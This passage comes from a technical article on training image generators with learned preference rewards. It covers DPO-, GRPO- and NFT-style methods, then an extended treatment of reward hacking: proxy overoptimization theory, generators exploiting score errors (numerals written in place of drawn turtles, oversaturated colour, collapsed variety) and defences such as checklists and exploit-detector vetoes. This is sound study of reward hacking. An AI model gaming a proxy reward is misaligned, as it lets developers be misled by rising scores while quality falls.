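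This holds for the harbors. With $\beta=1$, the sunrise's share went from 25 to 53 percent, a log ratio of 0.75, while the smear's fell to 7.2 percent, a log ratio of −1.25. The difference is 2.0, which equals the gap between their scores. So comparing a generator's probabilities with those of the original gives a reward model. DPO replaces $p^*$ with the generator being trained and adjusts that generator until the formula predicts people's votes.

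This works exactly for language models, which can calculate the probability of a whole answer, but an image generator can't do the same for an image, so Diffusion-DPO makes several approximations. As *PopAlign* (2024) explains, Diffusion-DPO defines the reward for a whole denoising chain instead of for the final image alone. It then uses Jensen's inequality to replace the loss with an upper bound that involves one random step at a time.

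The chain that led to a given image is still unknown, since the image may have come from another generator or from a camera. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) completes the derivation by replacing the unknown chain with the forward process, which simply adds noise to a finished image.

The resulting loss is easy to compute. Training takes the sunrise and the smear, adds noise $\epsilon$ to each to get $x_t$, and has both the new generator and the frozen original predict that noise:

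$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(-k\,(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)\big),\qquad \Delta=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\|^2.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the two predictions, $k$ is a constant that includes $\beta$, and $\Delta$ is the new generator's error minus the original's. The loss falls when the new generator improves more on the winner than on the loser. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this as nudging the generator toward winner-like denoising while keeping it close to the original.

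The anchor doesn't prevent the new generator from getting worse at both images, because the loss depends only on the difference between the change in error on the sunrise and the change in error on the smear. Suppose the original's error is 0.10 on both images. If the new generator's errors are 0.08 on the sunrise and 0.11 on the smear, the difference is −0.03. If they are 0.12 and 0.16, the difference is −0.04, so the loss is lower even though both errors are higher than the original's.

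Diffusion-DPO uses the least information about the four harbor pictures. A vote for the sunrise over the smear counts the same as a vote for the sunrise over the boats, and the method doesn't use the pier unless somebody votes on it. The original version also trains on a fixed set of images, so the generator gets no feedback on the new kinds of picture it produces as it improves.

### Training on noised copies of finished images

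Zheng and colleagues' method, DiffusionNFT, learns from the generator's own images, as GRPO does, but trains on them by adding noise, as Diffusion-DPO does. It first turns each score into a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$q=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $z$ is a scaling constant. With $z=1$, the sunrise gets 1, the boats 0.6, the pier 0.4 and the smear 0. Training then adds noise to each finished image. Since it knows both the image and the noise, it also knows the correct velocity $v$ between them. At one standard setting, the loss is

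$$\mathcal{L}=q\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2+(1-q)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-v\|^2,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the velocity that the new generator predicts and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the version that produced the images.

For the sunrise, only the first term remains, and it is ordinary training on a good example. For the smear, only the second term remains. The expression in parentheses is the mirror image of $v_\theta$ on the other side of $v_{\text{old}}$, so pulling the mirror image toward the smear pushes the generator away from it. If training could fit each image separately, the lowest loss would be at

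$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+(2q-1)(v-v_{\text{old}}).$$

The factor $2q-1$ is +1 for the sunrise, +0.2 for the boats, −0.2 for the pier and −1 for the smear. These values are the scores minus their average, so the method makes essentially the same comparison as GRPO. But it doesn't need step probabilities or a record of the denoising chain, and the developer can produce the images with any sampler.

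In direct comparisons, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It went from 24 to 98 percent on GenEval within about 1,000 training rounds, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95 percent. DiffusionNFT started much lower than Flow-GRPO because Zheng and colleagues left out guidance, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely.

This speed makes the method easy to destabilize. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that pushes the generator away from bad images, the scores collapsed almost at once. Training could also collapse when the newest generator always produced the training images, so they used a slow moving average of its successive versions instead. If the average moves too slowly, training takes impractically long. *DiffusionART* (2026) presents a replacement that doesn't need this tuning. On a video generator, it matched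 the late-stage scores of DiffusionNFT and a faster version of Flow-GRPO in about a twelfth of the GPU hours each needed.

### Better images from an unchanged generator

The simplest way to use the four scores is to show the user the highest-scoring image, the sunrise, and discard the rest. This method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of images generated. It needs no training, and it works with any reward model or with a person choosing. But each image shown takes n times as much computation to produce, and it is always one the original generator could have produced.

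Best-of-n can still push hard on a score. If no two images tie, its KL divergence from the original generator is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 3.2 for the best of 64, the largest number in Wu's experiment with chatbot answers. Going from 4 to 64 images multiplies the cost by 16 but the divergence by only 5.

ReNO, a method from 2024, looks for a better image instead of waiting for one. It keeps the generator $G$ fixed and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise $z$:

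$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\big[r(G(z,c),c)-\lambda K(z)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment, and $K(z)$ penalizes noise that no longer looks like an ordinary random draw. ReNO uses generators that produce an image in one step, so the gradient has to pass back through only that step. Starting from the noise that produced the pier, it might find nearby noise that produces a harbor scoring 1.5. Like ReFL, ReNO follows the reward model's gradient, so it can exploit the same mistakes in the reward model, but only with images the fixed generator can make. The search starts from scratch for each new prompt.

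Training only on selected images can also help. Xue and colleagues generated up to 256 images per prompt and trained on only the 8 best and 8 worst. The score rose faster per training step with larger pools, but generating the extra images took so much computation that they made this step optional.

### Cost, stability and pressure on the score

Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods. Some runs used the score from HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), and others used CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt. The table shows how much each method raised the score used in training.

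| Method | HPSv2.1 score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DPO hardly raised the score, even though Xue and colleagues gave it newly generated images during training. ReFL and DanceGRPO raised it by nearly the same amount, so GRPO can do about as well as a method that uses the reward's gradient, without needing that gradient. Xue and colleagues developed DanceGRPO, and they may have tuned the other methods less carefully. The table also measures only how much each method raised the score, not how good the pictures looked. Generators trained on HPSv2.1 alone tended to produce pictures with an unnatural, "oily" look.

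In the closest real counterpart to the harbor example, Liu and colleagues compared four training methods that differed only in how they used the group of images generated at each step. One trained on the highest-scoring image, one weighted the images by their scores, one applied DPO to the best and worst images, and the last was Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO raised the score the most on both PickScore and GenEval. DPO came second when it used images from a regularly updated generator, though setting its $\beta$ too low could make training collapse. Weighting by score brought no improvement over time, and Black and colleagues had also found it much less effective than DDPO.

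Diffusion-DPO usually takes the least compute to train, because it can reuse existing votes and doesn't have to generate or score any images. GRPO takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 24 GPUs, while Xue and colleagues used 8 for Stable Diffusion, 32 for larger image generators and 64 for text-to-video. ReFL needs few images, but its memory use becomes a problem for video. In 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that commercial generators mostly relied on DPO and ReFL, because earlier policy gradient methods had been unstable when trained on more than a small set of prompts, such as fewer than 100. Black and colleagues did train on 398 prompts, but all of them were names of animals.

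Two methods can also reach the same score with different side effects. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by several methods until its average aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0. One measure of how much the images differ from each other fell from 0.646 to 0.601 with DDPO, but only to 0.643 with DPOK. One would expect the smaller drop because DPOK's KL penalty keeps the model closer to the original. However, DPOK's images scored lower on ImageReward, at 0.79 compared with 0.90 for DDPO.

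### What people thought of the results

All these comparisons use automatic scores. Xue and colleagues also had human artists judge DanceGRPO's output on 240 prompts for the image generator FLUX, 200 for a text-to-video generator and 200 for one that animates a still image. The artists consistently preferred the results after training. Apparently, the reward model had not been trained on these artists' judgments, so their preference is much better evidence than a higher HPSv2.1 score. But the researchers chose the prompts themselves, and artists may care about different things than other viewers do.

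Black and colleagues judged DDPO's aesthetic training by the predictor's own score. Three years later, Yan and colleagues ran a user study comparing DDPO with SGPO, with both methods trained on PickScore. Recruited participants saw images made from the same Pick-a-Pic prompts and the same starting noise. They usually preferred SGPO's images to those from a larger version of Stable Diffusion trained with DDPO, and also to those from the same generator with no extra training. The study didn't compare DDPO's images with the untrained generator's, so it doesn't show whether people liked DDPO's any better.

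## What does reward hacking look like when nobody can state the target?

A reward model's score for a portrait combines how much people would like the portrait with the model's error. Training a generator to raise the score tends to raise both. When the target is a picture of six turtles, anyone can catch the error by counting the turtles. But when people can't say why they like a portrait, nobody has a rule to check it against, and they can easily mistake a higher error for a better portrait.

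### Selecting for appeal and for error

Suppose a generator makes 100 portraits and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The score is $S=A+E$, where $A$ is the portrait's true appeal and $E$ is the error. Suppose also that the two are independent and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning portrait scores about 3.5. Because appeal and error vary equally, true appeal accounts on average for only half of that score, or about 1.8, and error accounts for the rest.

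The reward model in this example is right on average across the 100 portraits. It overrates the winner because the developer picked that portrait for its high score, and an error in a portrait's favor raises its score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With averages of zero, the expected appeal of a portrait that scores $s$ is

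$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

If the reward model is less accurate, with an error standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the top score among 100 portraits rises to 5.6, but only 1.1 of that is real.

Even so, more selection always produces better portraits in this simple model. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, though still only half of that, about 2.7, is real improvement.

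### When an error is occasionally enormous

That stops being true if a few errors are very large. Suppose one portrait in 1,000 has a faint texture that adds 20 points to its score without making it more appealing. In a batch of 10, the texture hardly ever turns up, and the winner's real appeal averages 1.1. In a batch of 100, it turns up about a tenth of the time, and the average is 1.6. In a batch of 1,000, it turns up 63 percent of the time, and whenever it does, a portrait with the texture wins. The winner's average real appeal therefore falls to 1.0, while its average score rises from about 5 in a batch of 100 to about 15 in a batch of 1,000.

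This texture is a crude version of a heavy tail, in which ever larger errors keep turning up, but ever more rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of true quality and have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields outputs of only average quality. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, more selection keeps improving quality.

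They also proved that a KL penalty doesn't rule out the bad case. Suppose the original generator produces an image that scores 10,000 one time in a million. If a new generator produces it one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves the same, its average score is about 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.01, compared with 0.64 for picking the best of four images.

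We don't know how often real errors behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched deliberately for high-scoring nonsense and found only small gains. But their reassuring theoretical result requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they thought the errors probably were not.

For images, random samples may understate reward hacking, because gradient-based training can use the reward's gradient to find textures that raise the score instead of finding them by chance. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture greatly raise a classifier's output without adding anything meaningful. In its example of gradient-based training, the HPSv2.1 score rose while other scores and the visible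 quality of the images fell.

### Experiments with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those choices. They then selected or trained for a high proxy score and checked what happened to the gold score, which first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed

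$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Since independent bell-curve errors can't produce a fall, some other kind of error had to be involved.

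Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. It found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

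Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the allowed KL divergence $K$:

$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. They liken the process to choosing among draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, as in the portrait example. Under this law, additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. Taken literally, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a thousand would have to become a trillion. The law also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop training early, because once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further training can only exploit the proxy's errors.

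All these researchers could find the peak because they had a gold score. A developer who trains on people's taste sees only the proxy's score, which keeps rising both before and after the peak.

### One generator, four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator, Janus-Pro, with four different rewards. The first was HPS, the preference score of HPSv2. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present. The third was ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS and Grounding DINO. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight automatic scores.

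Each version mostly improved on scores similar to the one it trained on. Training on HPS raised HPS and LAION's aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the training reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality. PickScore and two broader measures did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains. The researchers plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores collapsed soon afterward.

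The pictures showed similar biases. HPS training produced vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated color, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in diffusion models, where preference rewards led to recurring styles and colors, and rewards that a program can verify led to missing or simplified backgrounds.

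Under all four settings, Janus-Pro also made structural mistakes, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The reward models failed even at this easy part of the problem, where people can say what is wrong. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had judged free of such artifacts and one that had them, and checked which image got the higher score, counting a tie as half right.

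| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53 percent is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic predictor's 42 percent is probably worse than chance, so a generator trained on it may be rewarded for artifacts. Grounding DINO and ORM were right about three quarters of the time when they scored the two images differently, but they usually gave both the same score. ImageReward did best of the existing models, perhaps because its annotators were told to put fidelity first.

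### More realism, lower marks for beauty

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is the researchers' own remedy. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure then rewrote the question using about 200 labeled images. The improved question covers irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

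Hong and colleagues added this score to each of the four settings and to an existing training recipe that combined several rewards. GPT-4o then graded how well the results matched the prompt, how realistic they were and how good they looked. The table shows the effect on HPS training for the small and large versions of Janus-Pro.

| Version | Training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
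|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7B | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS training improved the small model on all three measures, but it made the large model's images less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting. It also lowered the aesthetic grade when the reward included HPS, but raised it when added to Grounding DINO alone.

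Hong and colleagues consider the lower grade an expected trade-off for less exaggerated color. They may be right, but the results have two possible explanations. People may have liked the saturated pictures better, in which case ArtifactReward took away something they wanted, or GPT-4o may have the same unjustified bias toward vivid color as HPS, in which case nothing was lost. The study's other benchmark also used language models as judges, so it can't show which explanation is correct. To find out, people whose judgments did not train the reward model would have to compare the pictures.

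### Turtles, noise and look-alike animals

Earlier experiments produced cases that need no raters. Black and colleagues used a language model as the judge in one experiment, where some prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. When they rewarded large file sizes, the pictures eventually turned into noise, because noise is hard to compress.

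It is much harder to say whether the shift to artistic drawings under LAION's aesthetic predictor was hacking. Some people prefer drawings, and nobody had asked for photographs. Black and colleagues dealt with deterioration in general by looking through the saved versions of each generator and judging by eye which was the last one before it began to get worse.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a gradient-based method that raised the same aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as Black and colleagues' method. The animal pictures improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images. In other runs, training on people's preferences made the generator add detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

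*GARDO* (2025) uses a formal definition of hacking, in which a generator does well on the proxy reward but not on the true reward. This works when the true reward can be written down, but nobody can do that for taste. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses human judgment instead, so hacking occurs when scores increase but people judge the images to be worse or to have undesirable visual patterns. This is more useful, but a generator can fail any one kind of human judgment and pass the others. People can glance at two pictures and pick one, compare a picture carefully with what they asked for, or look at fifty pictures in a row.

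### The score rises and new people like the images less

The most direct test is to have fresh raters choose between two unlabeled pictures shown in random order, one from the original generator and one from the trained generator, both made from the same prompt and starting noise. Repeating this at several points in training gives a human version of Gao and colleagues' gold curve. If the score keeps rising while the share of raters who choose the trained generator's picture falls, training has passed the peak. Around 360 independent comparisons are enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points.

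*Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that DanceGRPO produced abnormal lighting and exaggerated highlights when trained on HPSv2.1, and darker tones and busy textures with blurry edges when trained on PickScore. A rival method scored slightly lower, but in randomized comparisons of 360 samples, people preferred its pictures 68 percent of the time for aesthetics and 69 percent for image quality. Ranking the two generators by score would therefore have put them in the wrong order. But raters didn't compare either one with the untrained generator, so DanceGRPO's pictures may still have been better than the untrained generator's, as the artists in Xue and colleagues' study thought.

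Researchers often use weaker substitutes for fresh raters. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the only human judge was one of its authors, who labeled each comparison once. Another common substitute is a reward model not used in training, which can catch crude failures. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" eventually dropped.

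However, scores other than the one being optimized often disagree. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator FLUX on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO, which raised that score from 0.310 to 0.367. The aesthetic score fell from 6.42 to 5.89, PickScore hardly moved, and ImageReward rose slightly, so whether this counts as hacking depends on which score is used to judge it. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) found a similar conflict when it selected starting noise for a high score. Gains on HPSv2 and PickScore often carried over to other preference models, but ImageReward rated the ordinary image higher more than half the time.

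Reward models can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a weakness. *JoLT* (2026) points out that HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore all shrink a picture to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it. None of them can therefore detect a flaw that disappears at that size. In the paper's tests of large images, the three models disagreed about the best method, and none consistently matched the human raters.

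People can share a weakness too. If the original raters chose vivid color because it stands out in a two-second comparison, new raters who also get two seconds will probably do the same. The test would then show success, as it would have with the stocking shoppers. The test also averages votes across people, so a generator could win 60 percent of them by delighting one group and annoying another.

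### A quick vote goes one way and a second look the other

People may like a picture at a glance but reject it once they remember what they asked for. Clark and colleagues' overly detailed drawings are one example. In another, from Chen and colleagues, a prompt for minimalism led to an oily, heavily rendered picture that HPSv2.1 scored high and a person scored low. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I*, a generator trained on HPSv3 scored high for superficial visual quality while missing details the prompt specified.

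People or a program can check whether a picture matches its prompt item by item, separately from judging how attractive it is. For example, is there a bicycle, is it red, and is the picture in black and white? In Chen and colleagues' experiments, FLUX's GenEval score fell from 66 to 52 percent after HPSv2.1 training with either Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO. A separate check like this would have revealed the problem while the preference score was still rising.

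A checklist covers only what somebody thought to put on it. It is also a proxy, and the numerals written above the turtles show what can happen when a generator trains against one. Some departures from a request are also a matter of degree. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes garbled text and a drift toward photorealism in cartoons. A judge can spot garbled text in a single image, but the drift is easier to judge next to the original generator's picture.

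It is harder to test whether a picture fails a person's considered judgment, because it may do so while still matching the prompt. Someone may click on the golden sunrise over the harbor and find it tiresome within a week. A test could be modeled on the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues. People would choose a picture from the original or the trained generator without knowing which made it, hang it up, and report weeks later whether it is still on the wall. If people choose the trained generator's pictures more often but are less likely to keep them, training has increased the pictures' immediate appeal at the expense of their lasting appeal. So far, the evidence that this happens to image generators is indirect and comes mostly from cases where the pictures also violated the prompt.

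The delay also creates problems. Researchers shouldn't ask for reasons in the meantime, because giving reasons can change the preference. People also tend to grow fonder of what they believe they chose, which could make a mediocre picture look like a lasting success. The later judgment is probably the right one for a picture on a bedroom wall, but for an advertisement that people see for two seconds, the quick vote may be what the developer should care about. Someone therefore has to decide what the picture is for before interpreting the test result.

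### Each picture pleases, and they all look alike

A generator can also win most head-to-head votes and still be worse to use. The four harbor pictures have scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0, and the original generator produces each picture a quarter of the time. If people vote as those scores predict, a trained generator that produces only the golden sunrise would beat the original in 71 percent of votes. New raters would approve of the training, and people who took a week to decide might too. But the trained generator no longer produces the gray pier for someone who wants it.

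Chen and colleagues measured this loss with 3,200 prompts that specify different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. As FLUX's HPSv2.1 score rose under Flow-GRPO, its coverage of art styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044. The measured similarity between faces rose from 0.280 to 0.391, and measured variety in layout and in photographic qualities such as lighting also fell. DanceGRPO showed the same pattern, though less severely. Because the prompts specify a style, part of the loss is a failure to follow requests. Still, someone checking one picture at a time could easily miss that faces are nearly identical across many prompts.

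Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Clark and colleagues saw it as a sign of flaws in existing rewards, while *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximizing the average reward, however good the reward is. The harbor example supports the second view, because its scores are perfectly accurate and the best generator without a KL penalty still makes only sunrises. Clark and colleagues also tried randomly disabling up to 95 percent of the aesthetic predictor's connections during training, but the pictures still collapsed. The 2024 paper explains that this merely replaces one reward to maximize with another.

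Errors in the reward model can make the loss of variety worse. When Chen and colleagues corrected a bias in HPSv2.1 and trained on the corrected score, style coverage rose to 0.253, higher than that of FLUX before this training. An accurate reward can explain why every picture for one prompt is a sunrise, but not why a generator ignores a request for black and white. Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent the loss of variety either. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked two measures of variety during ordinary DPO training and found that the outputs became progressively less varied.

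Raters have to see several outputs at once to judge how similar they are. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), people saw two grids of four images and picked the one with more variety, and each comparison received 10 votes. Automatic measures are cheaper and can match people's impressions. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a perfect correlation between one of its measures of facial variety and the choices of 25 participants. However, the test used only 22 pairs of images, and the perfect correlation suggests that most of them were easy to judge.

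Four images of harbors in a grid may differ from one another and still share a glow that the generator now gives to images of every subject. Detecting this requires comparing images from many prompts. Variety also isn't good in itself. When Clark and colleagues added a reward for differences between images, variety increased, but the images became overly stylized and their aesthetic score fell.

It is also unclear how much variety to aim for. If each harbor appeared as often as people would pick it out of the four, the smear would keep its 7 percent share, and one user in fourteen would get a picture in which the boats blur into the water.

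## What keeps training on a learned taste from going wrong?

The standard protection is the KL penalty, but *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that it mostly slows reward hacking. Generators trained with and without the penalty showed similar signs of hacking once they reached comparable scores. A method that trains slowly can therefore look safe just because it has made less progress, so *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods at equal scores.

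Switching to another reward model may not help much either. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trained a generator on each of two reward models, and both runs went wrong after about 1,000 steps. Faces became frontal and rigid, and invented detail piled up.

### Five million votes

Arena runs a public leaderboard where people vote between pictures without knowing which image generators made them. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena used around 5 million of these votes, more than three times as many as HPSv3's builders had. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. The team trained Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that accepts images, as a reward model that predicts the votes using the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, they slightly altered each picture's brightness,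 contrast and color and added faint noise so that the model would rely less on these details.

They then used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. They measured progress by having Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained generator's pictures with the original's for 1,000 other prompts.

When the reward model's score was the only reward, the score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. Even the best saved version won only 50.7 percent of its comparisons. The pictures stayed at least as attractive as before, but they left out more and more of what the prompts described. Ban and colleagues attribute this to using a single score, in which a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object.

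### Checklists, and when to apply them

To reward pictures separately for containing what the prompt requested, the team had a language model turn each prompt into a rubric of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. One prompt asks for a coloring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its rubric includes whether there are skulls and whether the skulls are tiny, and a picture without skulls automatically fails both questions. During training, an ordinary copy of Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions, and the share of yes answers became a second reward.

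The checklist alone did more harm than the votes alone, because the generator washed out detail and dropped scenery. The two rewards together worked much better than either one, but the generator tended to overdo the prompt's instructions. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because a checker can recognize that more easily than a shape in steam.

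The team therefore added questions about what should be absent, such as prominent objects that nobody requested. When these constraints applied to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background, in one case leaving a flat white field. The team then had a language model sort the prompts by how much freedom they left, and applied the constraints only to the strictest 31 percent. For example, "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the picture open, while a request for a spaceship "with no background" does not. Two of the researchers sorted 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model 89.5 percent of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

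The rewards have different scales, so the team rescaled each one to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each batch of pictures, then added them with equal weight. The table shows how often each trained generator beat the original according to two judges, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
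| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes + checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Votes + checklist + constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Votes + checklist + constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| The same, with exploit detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| The same, with exploit detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the generators with no detectors and with the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

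Both judges rated combining votes with the checklist much better than using votes alone. They disagreed about the constraints, which made hardly any difference in GPT-5.4's judgments. Gemini models had written the questions and sorted the prompts, so Gemini may favor pictures that fit its own interpretation of a prompt. However, when the team repeated the experiment with PickScore instead of its own reward model, both judges clearly favored limiting the constraints to strict prompts.

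Using several rewards is not enough on its own. Ban and colleagues trained a generator using the recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and other scores. The generator won only 29.0 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini.

### A veto that pays nothing for good behavior

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of their best generator and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted toward photorealism when the prompt named another style. For example, a scene requested in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow came out looking like a photograph. The team wrote a detector question for each exploit and a rule for when it applied, since photorealism is fine in a picture that should look like a photograph.

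The detectors act only on the preference score. If $z$ is a picture's rescaled preference score, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit that matters for the prompt and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

Suppose someone asks for a cartoon fox, and three pictures have preference scores of 1.5, 0.4 and −0.8. The first looks like a photograph, so the veto cuts its score to 0. The other two keep their scores, so the cartoon with 0.4 now ranks first. If the photographic fox had scored −0.8, the veto would have left its score unchanged.

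The veto won 63.5 percent of Gemini's comparisons, while rewarding pictures for passing the detector won 52.6 percent. If each passing picture gets 1 extra point, the scores become 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2. The photographic fox still wins, and the dull third picture gains a point just for not looking like a photograph. The veto adds no points for avoiding an exploit, so training doesn't push the generator toward pictures that merely satisfy the detector.

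The veto did no better overall than leaving the detectors out, which gave 64.2 percent, but it changed what the generator did well. Clean text accounted for 9 percent of its wins, compared with 3 percent without detectors, and following the prompt accounted for 16 percent, compared with 9 percent. The two generators also often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts.

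This suggested combining them. Training had stored its changes to each generator's weights separately from the original weights, so the team could apply half of each set of changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{average}}=\tfrac12\Delta_{\text{no detectors}}+\tfrac12\Delta_{\text{veto}}.$$

The result had a win rate of 66.0 percent without further training. Averaging two saved versions from a single run gave 64.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error. With PickScore as the preference reward, the gap was much larger, at 62.6 percent versus 56.1 percent.

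### What Arena's voters chose

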